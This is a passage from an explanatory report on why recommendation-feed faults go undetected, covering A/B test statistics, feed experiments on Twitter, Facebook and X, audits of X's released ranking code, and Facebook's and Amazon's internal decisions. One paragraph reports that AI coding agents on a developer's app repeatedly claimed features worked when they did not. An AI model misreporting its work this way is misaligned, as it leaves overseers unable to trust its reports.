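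These cases suggest that ordinary data faults cause many gaps between offline and live results, though such faults are again the easiest to confirm.

### How an average hides a fault

An A/B test measures real behaviour, but usually as an average over everyone in the test, so a fault that badly affects a few sessions may hardly change the average.

Suppose 10% of sessions normally include a click. A fault affects one session in 200 and cuts the click rate there by a fifth, from 10% to 8%. The overall rate falls by 0.5% of 2 percentage points, which is 0.01 points. A common rule of thumb for the number of sessions needed in each arm of a test is

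n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect and σ² measures how much individual sessions vary. (The 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.) For a 10% click rate, σ² is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The whole-site test therefore needs 16 × 0.09 / 0.0001² = 144 million sessions in each arm. A test of the affected sessions alone needs 16 × 0.09 / 0.02² = 3,600.

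Collecting those 3,600 sessions still requires much more traffic than that, because only one session in 200 is affected. In the table's third case, engineers look at a segment that contains all the affected sessions but is ten times as large as it needs to be.

| Sessions compared | Fall in click rate | Needed in the comparison, per arm | Total traffic needed, per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 0.01 points | 144 million | 144 million |
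| A segment of 5% that includes the affected sessions | 0.2 points | 360,000 | 7.2 million |
| Affected sessions only | 2 points | 3,600 | 720,000 |

An app with 10 million sessions a day that gives each version 5% of its traffic collects 7 million sessions per version in two weeks. That is almost ten times as many as it needs if the engineers know exactly which sessions to compare, but slightly too few if they know only the broad segment. A whole-site comparison would take more than nine months. X tested its fix for missing mutuals for little more than a weekend.

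The narrow test requires knowing which sessions to examine. A company can easily compare countries, devices and languages, but the affected sessions may have something less obvious in common. At Target, poor recommendations clustered among slow-selling products in a few categories. A company is also unlikely to have set up a segment for users whose moderation flags arrive a few seconds late.

Checking 10,000 segments at a 5% significance level would flag about 500 even if none had a fault. A threshold strict enough to produce about one false alarm raises the number of affected sessions needed from 3,600 to roughly 10,000, which the app in the example could collect in two weeks. Defining a segment that matches the fault remains the harder part.

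Even a perfectly targeted test would miss some faults. If both arms use the same broken component, such as Google Play's outdated table, comparing them won't reveal the fault. A fault can also raise the metric the company tracks. For example, skipping Facebook's demotions might look like an improvement in a test that counts clicks and comments.

A/B tests also have errors unrelated to averages. Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games platform Roblox, argue in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) that these tests often favour the existing ranker because its earlier rankings shaped most of the data used to train the new one.

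*A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) shows that an A/B test can pick the worse ranker more often than an offline comparison does. Suppose two rankers have true click rates of 5.0% and 5.1%. An offline test that uses the same records for both might estimate each rate 0.3 percentage points too high, but the order would still be right. In an A/B test, the two groups contain different people, so the test might estimate the lower rate 0.1 points too high and the higher rate 0.1 points too low, which would reverse the order.

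### What live tests catch

Despite these limits, dropping live tests would be a mistake. All three of Airbnb's price rules lost bookings, and the third had passed its offline test. Without an A/B test, Airbnb would probably have released it. Disney's engineers screened two repairs to a recommender on stored data and could not tell whether the repairs or the data were at fault.

A live test can also reveal harm to something the designers were not trying to change. In *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026), a delivery company tested three versions of a new ranker. The company's earlier offline gains had consistently carried over to live use, and the first version again brought more orders. But two of the three tests also showed a statistically significant fall in advertising revenue, which was 0.43% for the last version. The team attributed the fall to the new ranker having improved beyond the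 older one that the advertising system still used. That may be right, but the test shows only that revenue fell. The company released the new ranker despite the loss.

Reporting results by segment reveals some of the differences that averages hide. LinkedIn's new feed ranker increased time spent by 2.10% overall, but by 2.38% among people who visit daily and only 0.82% among those who visit monthly. New members showed no statistically significant change, which may mean that the ranker had no effect on them or that there were too few of them to detect one. After the release, an automatic alarm can also monitor each segment and compare it with its own past, which catches a sudden fault in a component that all users share.

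Many companies also keep a holdout, a small random group of users who stay on the old version for months. This makes it easier to detect losses that are too small to detect one at a time. If ten releases each lower the click rate by 0.01 points, the combined loss is 0.1 points, and detecting it takes about 1.4 million sessions in each group, compared with 144 million for the loss from a single release. The holdout would not show which release was responsible. For a fair comparison, engineers also have to keep retraining the old ranker. Otherwise it gradually gets worse, and the new one looks better than it is.

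Offline tests can cover some of what live tests miss, because engineers choose which cases go into them. The job-search team in *SAGE* (2026) includes extra rare queries, such as those in foreign languages, when it selects candidates offline. Its live experiments focus on precisely measuring the main channels, such as email and the home page. A ranker that handles Portuguese job titles badly is therefore more likely to fail the offline test than the live one, provided the offline test includes Portuguese queries.

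## Field experiments on engagement-ranked feeds

When a company A/B tests a ranker, it measures what it hopes to improve. Those tests rarely cover how an engagement-based feed affects its readers when every component works as built. Academic researchers have studied this in experiments, most of which compare an engagement-based feed with a chronological one.

### Posts people click and posts they want

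For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users between 11 and 27 February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranker would have shown and the ten newest posts from followed accounts. Participants then rated all of the posts in random order. They judged each author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them similar posts.

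The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely the answers vary in the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political posts | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
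| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

The ranked feed made readers feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make them happier and less angry, because companies test their rankers on whether users come back.

The differences in the last two rows are easy to exaggerate. Answers counted as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", so one SD is at most 1 point. A difference of 0.06 SD is therefore equivalent to at most 6 posts in 100 moving from "indifferent" to "yes". For political posts, the difference is equivalent to at most 18 in 100 moving one step toward "no". Users slightly preferred the ranker's selection as a whole, but liked its political posts less than the newest political posts.

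Twitter's ranker was almost certainly promoting engagement. Bouchaud and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, found that it cut the visibility of posts with no likes by 88%. They counted the likes weeks later, though, so some of those posts may have had none because the ranker had shown them to few people.

Milli and colleagues also simulated an alternative feed, in which they sorted each person's roughly twenty posts by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about the same amount towards the other side.

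Many posts tie because there are only three possible answers. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, instead of at random, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more posts from their own side.

The pool had only twenty posts, and Twitter's ranker had chosen about half of them. A real feed could draw on a larger pool to include more civil posts by political opponents, which users might welcome. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They were reacting to single posts, so the results don't show whether any change in their attitudes lasted.

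Another problem is that Musk announced the change to Twitter's block counts on the second day of the study, so the study's averages cover more than one version of the ranker.

### A moving comparison on Facebook

The same problem affected the best-known experiment of this kind, which Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran with Meta during the 2020 US election and reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. From 24 September to 23 December, they gave a randomly chosen group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds and left a control group on the usual ones.

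People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. The researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

Facebook's usual feed used engagement predictions to rank posts and demoted suspect ones. The chronological feed did neither, so the experiment compared a whole ranking system with none. The rise in untrustworthy posts may have happened because suspect posts were no longer demoted.

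A year later, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the usual feed had changed during the study. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary emergency ("break-glass") changes, partly to make untrustworthy news less visible, and the original paper did not report them. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% from 3 November 2020.

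Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. A rough calculation shows how much of this difference the emergency measures could explain. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the ranked feed's share was about 59. If the measures cut the ranked share by 24% on the 51 days of the experiment from 3 November onwards, and not on the 40 days before, the ranked share would have averaged about 68 without them, which is 32% lower than the chronological share. If the measures applied throughout, the ranked share without them would have been 22% lower than the chronological share.

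On these assumptions, the criticism weakens the finding but does not reverse it. However, the two teams measured different things. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, while the original study counted posts by users with at least two reports against them. A surge of false stories around the election could also have distorted the 24%. Meta has not published the exact timing and effect of most of the changes, so outsiders cannot do the calculation properly.

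The original team published a reply alongside the criticism. They had already acknowledged in their paper that the results might have differed under another ranking system. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the algorithm change publicly but that the researchers had not discussed it widely.

Random assignment still made the two groups comparable, so the experiment was a valid measure of the difference between two feeds in late 2020. It is much weaker evidence about Facebook's ranker in an ordinary month. The researchers had registered their design in advance, as good practice requires, but Meta had no duty to register changes to the system under study.

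### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues removed the ranking algorithm from the feeds of people who already had it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people start using one. The study did not need X's cooperation, because in 2023 users could choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. In July, the researchers randomly assigned US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep using it for an average of seven weeks. About three-quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the ranked feed beforehand.

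| At the end of the study | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then ranked | Ranked throughout | Ranked, then chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Called investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

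People who switched to the ranked feed moved to the right on current issues, by 0.12 SD on an index of all the policy and news questions, but people who switched away from it did not move back. Neither switch had a detectable effect on party loyalty or on affective polarization, the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one.

Gauthier and colleagues favour the explanation that the ranker influenced whom people followed. The ranked feed showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed did, and liberal posts 3% more often. It showed posts by political activists 27% more often and posts by news organisations 58% less often. Some users new to the ranked feed began following conservative activists. Users who left the ranked feed kept following the same accounts, so they still saw those accounts' posts in the chronological feed.

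If an earlier ranker helped to choose the sources in a chronological feed, that feed is not a neutral baseline. Milli's comparison may then understate the effect Twitter's ranker had over the years, and the Facebook study may have found no political effects partly because the researchers switched the algorithm off too late.

Another possible explanation is that people who seek out a chronological feed may respond differently from other users. They were older and better educated and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. The finding about switching to the ranked feed also comes from only 1,206 people, and most participants reported their own compliance.

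The experiment cannot show whether anyone at X intended the political tilt. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a tilt towards right-wing content when Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, under different owners. A ranker could develop such a tilt without anyone designing it to if conservative posts drew more replies per view. A deliberate boost would look much the same in the feeds the researchers collected.

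### Rearranging feeds without the company

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, varied only how much partisan animosity users saw on X, whereas switching to chronological order changes many things about a feed at once. Their browser extension intercepted X's ranked feed before it was displayed and used a language model to find political posts expressing attitudes such as contempt for the other party, support for political violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation. It then moved those posts down or added more of them.

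An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that the team recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, left their feeds unchanged for three days, and then altered them for seven. Posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes normally made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

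In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension cut exposure to these posts by 91%. Participants then felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other, with 529 people, exposure rose by 23% and feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees. Oddly, the much smaller change in exposure had at least as large an effect. The added posts agreed with the reader's own politics, which may have made them more persuasive. But both estimates are so uncertain that the true effects could be close to zero or nearly twice as large.

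Participants also reported less anger and sadness while reading the cleaner feed, but not in a survey afterwards. Three-quarters of all participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The effect on engagement is less clear. The 2024 version found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. According to ScienceBlog, the published version reports that people with cleaner feeds spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, but engaged with the posts they saw at a slightly higher rate.

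*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test, which used a similar extension on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' own rankings or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. Another two replaced political posts with ones that challenged party stereotypes or that a language model predicted both parties would value. The fifth added news from 95 sources.

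Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. On average, active use fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X. The researchers do not know why use rose on X.

Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests this may be because the team had not tested its rankers on users beforehand, or because reading more about the other side is "kind of a downer". A company that judged the five rankers by user satisfaction would have rejected them as a group.

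The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people read social media on phones. A platform that adopted one of these rankers might see a larger effect, because it could change every feed and writers would adapt to what the new ranking promoted. The effect might instead be smaller if writers learned to imitate curiosity and compassion. An experiment on scattered volunteers cannot test either possibility. Attrition was high, with 16,823 responses to the first survey and 3,739 to the last, although the people who left did not differ significantly from those who stayed.

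### Whether this is a failure at all

Milli's result for political posts supports the view that engagement ranking optimises the wrong thing. People engage with posts they say they would rather not see, much as the guest in Kleinberg and colleagues' example eats potato chips they would rather not eat.

Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than survey answers. Telling a survey that you don't want angry political posts takes no effort and sounds respectable, whereas reading them takes time you could have spent on something else. A person might also find a post unpleasant and still be glad to have seen it. If so, the ranker is serving people's real preferences, and the survey has measured how they would like to see themselves.

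But users' behaviour gives conflicting evidence about which feed they prefer. About a quarter of the people in Gauthier's experiment had deliberately left X's default feed for the chronological one. When the researchers moved some of them back, those people were more likely to keep up their use of X. Anyone inferring preferences from behaviour therefore has to decide whether to go by the choice of feed or by continued use. The other three-quarters had stayed on the default, which reveals little about their preferences because it took no decision.

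X users became more engaged when they gained a ranked feed, and Facebook and Instagram users spent less time on the apps when they lost one. A company that sells advertising may want that engagement, so one could also argue that the ordering was a deliberate choice and that users' preferences are irrelevant to whether it worked. The argument is weaker when the company has publicly promised something else, as Facebook did in 2018 when it reweighted its feed towards what it called meaningful interactions.

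Engagement today is also only a proxy for what a company wants, which presumably includes keeping its users over the long term. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. Where that is true, a company that ignores the answers is making a mistake by its own standard. Users also spent 19 seconds a day more on X with rankers designed for another purpose than with X's own ranker. This is thin evidence that X's ranker fell short of the company's goals, because X may have been optimising for phones, advertising revenue or something else that the researchers did not measure.

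The experiments show that a gap between engagement and stated preference existed for political posts on Twitter in early 2023, and that users' choices of whom to follow do not fully explain it. They also show that a feed can be made less hostile without losing much engagement. They cannot settle whose preferences should count. Someone may sincerely want to read insults about the other party, and a feed ranked by stated preference would show them, although the targets and the wider public might object.

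Milli and colleagues only simulated a feed ranked by what people said they wanted. A platform could test whether those survey answers reflect real preferences by giving users such a feed for several months and letting them switch back at any time. If most of them returned to the engagement-ranked feed and said they were happy there, the case for trusting behaviour as a measure of what people want would be much stronger. If they stayed, it would be hard to keep arguing that their clicks had shown what they wanted.

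## Released code, internal documents and interviews

Experiments can measure how a feed affects its readers, but they can't show why a company leaves a problem in place. Published code, leaked or subpoenaed documents, and interviews with engineers come closer to explaining that. They point to four reasons a ranking fault may last: nobody has noticed it, people have noticed it but not found the cause, they know the cause but consider the repair too expensive, or the company profits from the fault.

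### What X has published

Twitter published much of its ranking code in March 2023. According to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), no other very large platform had released code in such detail before. The company made two more major releases after it was renamed X.

| Release | What X published | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The code that assembles and ranks the For You feed | Trained models, data and many settings |
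| September 2025 | A single update adding about 65,000 lines, with links to Grok, xAI's language model | Models, Grok's instructions and the live settings |
| January 2026, updated in May | A new, separate codebase and, from May, a small trained model | The full-size ranker |

A file that accompanied the 2023 code listed how much each predicted action counted: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author engaged with. A reply counted as much as 27 likes. The analysis from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics put it at 27 retweets, which would be 54 likes. The 2025 code has 30 such weights, all set to zero by default, so every post would score zero with the published values. The live values come from settings that X did not release.

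PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that in January 2026 Elon Musk promised to publish all the code that decides which posts and advertisements people see on X, with a new release every month. The code released ten days later was far smaller than the old repository. It had about 100 files and just under 10,000 lines, according to AlternativeTo's *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license*.

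X (2026) said in the accompanying notes that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is an input that an engineer has chosen and prepared for the ranker, such as the number of likes a post already has. The new ranker instead learns what is relevant from the sequence of things a user has liked, replied to and shared. X said this made its data pipelines much simpler.

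The claim concerns only how the model judges relevance, and many hand-written rules remain around the model. One lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, and another adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. Filters remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that contain muted words.

The notes for the May update complicate the claim further by listing new software that fetches engagement counts, language codes and "mutual follow scores" for each post. These look like hand-engineered features, although X may use them for filtering, advertising or record-keeping rather than ranking. Two months later, X's head of product said that data about mutuals had been missing from the algorithm. The notes and that remark can both be true if the software fetched the score but the ranker didn't use it, or if X had switched that component off.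 Someone reading the code in May could have found the component and wrongly concluded that friends' posts were being boosted.

### Following a post back to its sources

Bekavac and Mayer audited the repository that X updated in September 2025, not the newer one. The audited code has roughly 615,000 lines across dozens of services, too many to read in full, so they started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the code and data that produced it.

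To decide what to look for, they listed the components that X had publicly described as live or recently changed. They then checked that the timeline-building software could reach each one, and traced each component's inputs until they found the source or ran out of published code. Finally, they graded each component by how much an outsider could inspect.

| Level | What an outsider can see | Example from X |
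|---|---|---|
| 1. Fully inspectable | The logic and its numbers | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| 2. Dependent on settings | The logic, but not the numbers in live use | The factor that lowers posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
| 3. Interface only | A request to another system and the kind of answer it returns | The labels Grok attaches to posts |
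| 4. Opaque | A name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into the feed |

One test of the scheme used a reply written by a user with a blue checkmark and considered for someone who does not follow that user. The released code shows that the reply must be less than 48 hours old. An external model that was not released then predicts 15 kinds of engagement, and unpublished weights combine the predictions into a score. The score is multiplied by two more factors, one because the post is a reply and the other because it comes from an account the reader does not follow. Both are 0.75 by default, so together they cut the score to 0.5625 of its earlier value. An auditor can tell that such a reply probably faces a penalty, but not how large the penalty is in live use, what the score was beforehand, or whether anyone sees the reply.

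The audit found 13 places where running code depends on something X did not release: three at level 2, six at level 3 and four at level 4. The missing pieces include both ranking models, the live weights, the definitions of Grok's labels and the process that selects evergreen posts. Bekavac and Mayer conclude that the components that decide what X filters and how it ranks fall into the two least inspectable levels. That is slightly too strong, since the 48-hour limit is at level 1 and they put the weights at level 2. Still, nobody can calculate a post's score from the released formula, because it lacks both the predictions and the weights.

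The audit also showed that searching the code for suspicious names can mislead. The 2025 update rebuilt the feed around one main pipeline but left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository. The old files refer to 36 settings that are no longer defined. Some belonged to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links, and another let posts by verified authors skip a check. A reader could easily have reported these as hidden settings that X still uses. Bekavac and Mayer say they would have made such mistakes themselves if they hadn't checked which code the feed could reach.

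### What published code can verify

Complete code can expose a wrong formula, as it did with Reddit's misplaced sign. Partial code can disprove a company's claim more easily than it can confirm one. X's 2025 code contains a Grok label for a post's political leaning, with a comment stating that the label is only for tracking and does not affect recommendations. A single line that used the label for ranking would have disproved the comment. The auditors found no such line, but they could not rule out that an unreleased service reads the label. They also found that the software can count the left-wing, right-wing and neutral posts it serves to each user and record the totals with the user's ID. This feature is off by default, and it is not known whether X has turned it on.

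Published code also goes out of date. In 2023 Musk said the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository received only two substantial updates after its first release, in July 2023 and September 2025. If X kept to Musk's schedule, it changed the live system roughly 400 to 800 times between those updates. X released a new repository in January 2026, but its help pages still referred to the older one when Bekavac and Mayer did their audit.

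The small model that X added in May lets outsiders run tests as well as read the code. They can give it a user's history and a set of posts, change one detail, and see whether the order changes. Such a test could reveal a tendency worth investigating, but the full-size ranker might behave differently, since even equally accurate rankers can disagree about individual posts.

Outsiders also cannot check that the published software is what X runs. A partial solution now exists for language models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that mathematically proves that a particular model generated a particular reply. It needs about 72 times as much computing power per chip as running the model normally. Even if engineers adapted the method to feeds and made it efficient enough to use, it would prove only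 which model ran, so a ranker with a missing field or an outdated table would still pass.

On the day of the January release, Musk called the algorithm "dumb" and said it needed "massive improvements", according to a report carried by LexisNexis. Users across the political spectrum said their reach had dropped sharply, and some suspected censorship. Users could not tell from the released code whether a model had lowered its predictions, a moderation label had removed their posts, or people had lost interest.

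### Faults that nobody sees

Interviews help to explain why a company's own engineers may miss a fault. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers who ran machine learning models in fields such as finance, chatbots and self-driving cars. Their companies monitored the models, but the alerts often went off when nothing important was wrong. One engineer admitted to ignoring most alerts and estimated that about 90% needed no immediate action.

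Ignoring alerts is a reasonable habit, though it predictably leads teams to miss some real faults. If a team gets 50 alerts a week and 45 can wait, checking each one thoroughly wastes most of the effort. But a stale table or a slightly wrong input is likely to produce an alert that looks like one of the 45. Adding more checks can make this worse by adding more false alarms.

Tests have a similar weakness when a correct system gives variable answers. Parnin, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Building Your Own Product Copilot*, interviewed 26 engineers who were adding language-model assistants to their products. Some ran each test ten times and counted it as passed if at least seven runs succeeded. This keeps harmless variation from blocking a release, but a feature that fails one time in five because of a real fault would still pass about 88% of the time.

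*Every Card Will Show*, published in August 2026, describes Christopher Meiklejohn's two days of trying to repair the home screen of Zabriskie, his small social app for music and other arts. The screen shows a selection of cards, such as a live concert, a recommendation or a deadline, that changes five times a day. By his account, the earlier code, tests, audits and mathematical proofs all indicated that the algorithm was correct, but they "were not checking the same thing". He wrote on his own site that none of them contained a statement of the whole problem.

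An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose six cards are available and each version of the screen has room for four.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Test: does the software recognise an available card? | Yes |
| Audit: does every version of the screen contain four cards? | Yes |
| Proof: does the software always choose the four with the highest priority? | Yes |
| Does every available card appear at least once a day? | No, if the priorities never change |

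The last two cards never appear. The proof is valid and in a sense guarantees this fault. A more careful proof of the same statement would not have helped, because the statement omits the requirement in the last row.

This is one developer's account of a small app, and nothing in it suggests that the cards came from a learned ranker. AI agents also write most of Zabriskie's code and tests, which may make such mistakes more common. In May, Meiklejohn had described a redesign that passed all 543 tests, although its cards did not respond to a tap and its main image was a black rectangle. In two weeks he recorded 56 notable failures and added 52 safeguards, each written for a failure that had already happened. In 27 of the failures, an agent had claimed that something worked and he found that it did not. These counts do not show that the safeguards were useless, since he may have built more features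 or recorded failures more diligently.

Larger companies can have the same problem with requirements. In *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2022) interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations and found that product teams often gave model teams only vague requirements. A model team can then meet its accuracy target before anyone has decided how the product should treat a discount, a rare item or a friend's post.

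Facebook's internal documents show how two reasonable parts of a ranking system can fail together. *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) drew on documents disclosed by the former employee Frances Haugen. In 2019, a Facebook data scientist found that ranking scores had no upper limit. A typical post might score in the hundreds, but a few reached a billion. Facebook could demote a suspect post by halving its score, but a post that had scored a billion would still be at the top of the feed. A test of the demotion would have shown that it halved scores correctly. Meta has not said whether this problem was related to the demotion failure that its engineers noticed in 2021.

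### Faults that people see but cannot trace

Facebook's engineers saw misinformation surge in October 2021 but did not fix the fault until the following March. Interviews by Shankar and colleagues suggest that such faults are hard to trace partly because past experience helps so little. The engineers they interviewed described many rare bugs, each with its own cause. Many of these bugs had the same symptom, a model that did well on stored data but badly in live use, so the symptom gave little indication of where to look.

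Many engineers dealt with declining performance by regularly retraining the model on new data. This is often sensible, because user behaviour changes and old data become less useful. But retraining can also erase a pattern the model learned from bad records before anyone identifies it. The team sees the figures recover and has no reason to keep looking, although the process that produced the bad records may still be in place.

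X's treatment of verified accounts shows how effects become harder to trace when learned rules replace written ones. In March 2023, the code multiplied the score of a verified author's post by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. An engineer who thought this was too much could find the two numbers and change them. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 feed no longer used these boosts. However, the ranker still received an author's verification status as an input and could learn to raise or lower posts on that basis.

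Even the complete model would not contain a number to compare with the old 4. An engineer would have to score the same posts with the status switched on and off and compare the results. The difference might vary between users and topics, and it might change after the next round of training. Only X can run that test on the full-size ranker, and it has not published a result.

Labels from a language model may also be hard to reproduce. When X switches on this part of the system, Grok's labels for spam, gore, violence and adult content can remove a post from the feed. The software stores each post's labels, so repeated requests get the same answer, but running Grok on the post again may produce a different label. An engineer investigating a complaint could therefore find that a post was marked as spam, rerun the check, and get a clean result. Bekavac and Mayer raise this as a problem for auditors,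 but X's own staff would presumably face it too, even with full access to Grok's instructions.

### Faults that cost too much to fix

Engineers do not always repair a fault after finding its cause. Those in Shankar and colleagues' study commonly added hand-written rules on top of their models to block known bad outputs. Such a rule takes much less time than collecting new data, retraining the model and testing it again, but it leaves the model unchanged. The next engineer then has to understand the model, the rule and how they interact, which makes a proper repair harder than before. Anthropic's workaround for its missing token also hid a second bug for months.

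X might want to remove hand-written features and rules partly because each one needs data, maintenance and someone who remembers what it is for. The three abandoned pipelines in X's repository are weak evidence of how such code accumulates, because X may have deleted them internally without cleaning up the public copy.

Replacing the rules with one large model can also make the ranking harder to repair. Suppose a feed shows too many posts from strangers. If a written rule multiplies those posts' scores by 0.75, an engineer can try 0.6 and test it the same day. If the excess comes from patterns the model has learned, the team may need new training data or a new training objective, and either could disturb other parts of the ranking. Under pressure, the team will probably add a penalty outside the model, and X's 2026 code still has a rule there.

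A company's estimate of how hard a change would be deserves some suspicion when the company would prefer not to make it. Meta told a Dutch court that making its chronological feeds stay on would take six to twelve months, but it reported finishing most of the work about three months after the first ruling. Estimates can also go out of date without anyone noticing, as did Anthropic's belief that exact top-k was too slow.

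### Faults that pay

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour conversations between friends and family, which it called "meaningful social interactions", over passive reading and watching. Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Facebook was also worried about a decline in comments and other interactions during 2017, according to internal documents reported in the Wall Street Journal (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021, *Facebook tried to make its platform a healthier place. It got angrier instead.*).

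Facebook's new formula gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction such as "love" or "angry" or for a share without added text, and 30 for a substantial comment. Facebook adjusted the points according to how close the people involved were. The formula did not distinguish conversations from quarrels, and staff soon warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it scored well. One internal memo described "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

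The "angry" reaction is the clearest case because a single number, the reaction's weight, caused the failure. Merrill and Oremus traced that weight through several revisions. The last two columns apply each weight to an invented post with 10 likes and 30 angry reactions and compare its score with that of a post that has 100 likes and no other reactions.

| Period | Value of an angry reaction, in likes | Score of the angry post | Above the post with 100 likes? |
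|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 160 | Yes |
| From 2018 | 4 | 130 | Yes |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 55 | No |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 10 | No |

By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and low-quality news. That year and again later, staff proposed giving these reactions less weight in ranking posts. The change was technically trivial because it involved only one number, but the company did not make it until 2020.

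The documents suggest that the obstacle was partly one of principle. Some managers did not want to treat one emotion as worth less than another. Their view has some merit, because people also react angrily to important news, such as a report of corruption or a factory closure.

In 2020, a Facebook team sought to improve users' wellbeing by removing a boost for posts that were likely to spread through long chains of shares. According to an internal memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to adopt it if it significantly reduced meaningful interactions, an engagement measure that the company had first used as a stand-in for users' wellbeing.

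According to the documents, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence after Facebook set the value of an angry reaction to zero, and their activity on the site did not fall. The company had put off the change for at least a year to avoid a drop in activity. It could have found out sooner with an A/B test that activity would not fall, although a test on a few users might have missed how publishers respond to a change that affects everyone.

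Facebook disputed the broader accusation. A spokesman told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. The company also said it was working to reduce the reach of posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry reactions. In August 2021 it said it was expanding tests that gave predicted comments and shares less weight for political posts. The leaked papers are good evidence of what some employees knew and proposed, but weaker evidence of why executives decided as they did, because Haugen chose which papers to copy and many record only one side of an argument.

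In September 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued Amazon for illegally maintaining a monopoly. Part of the complaint concerns advertisements in search results. Amazon's staff called advertisements "defects" if they had little or no relevance to the shopper's search. The commission alleges that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told executives to accept more of them because the advertising revenue outweighed the sales Amazon lost by making its search worse.

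Invented figures show how a worse results page could be worth more. They cover 1,000 searches.

| | Relevant results only | With irrelevant advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 100 | 97 |
| Profit from purchases, at $3 each | $300 | $291 |
| Clicks on the added advertisements | 0 | 30 |
| Revenue from those clicks, at $0.80 each | $0 | $24 |
| Total | $300 | $315 |

The change would fail an A/B test that counted purchases but pass one that counted profit. Neither test would detect shoppers who gradually give up on Amazon's search. The commission argues that Amazon could disregard this risk because shoppers and sellers had few good alternatives.

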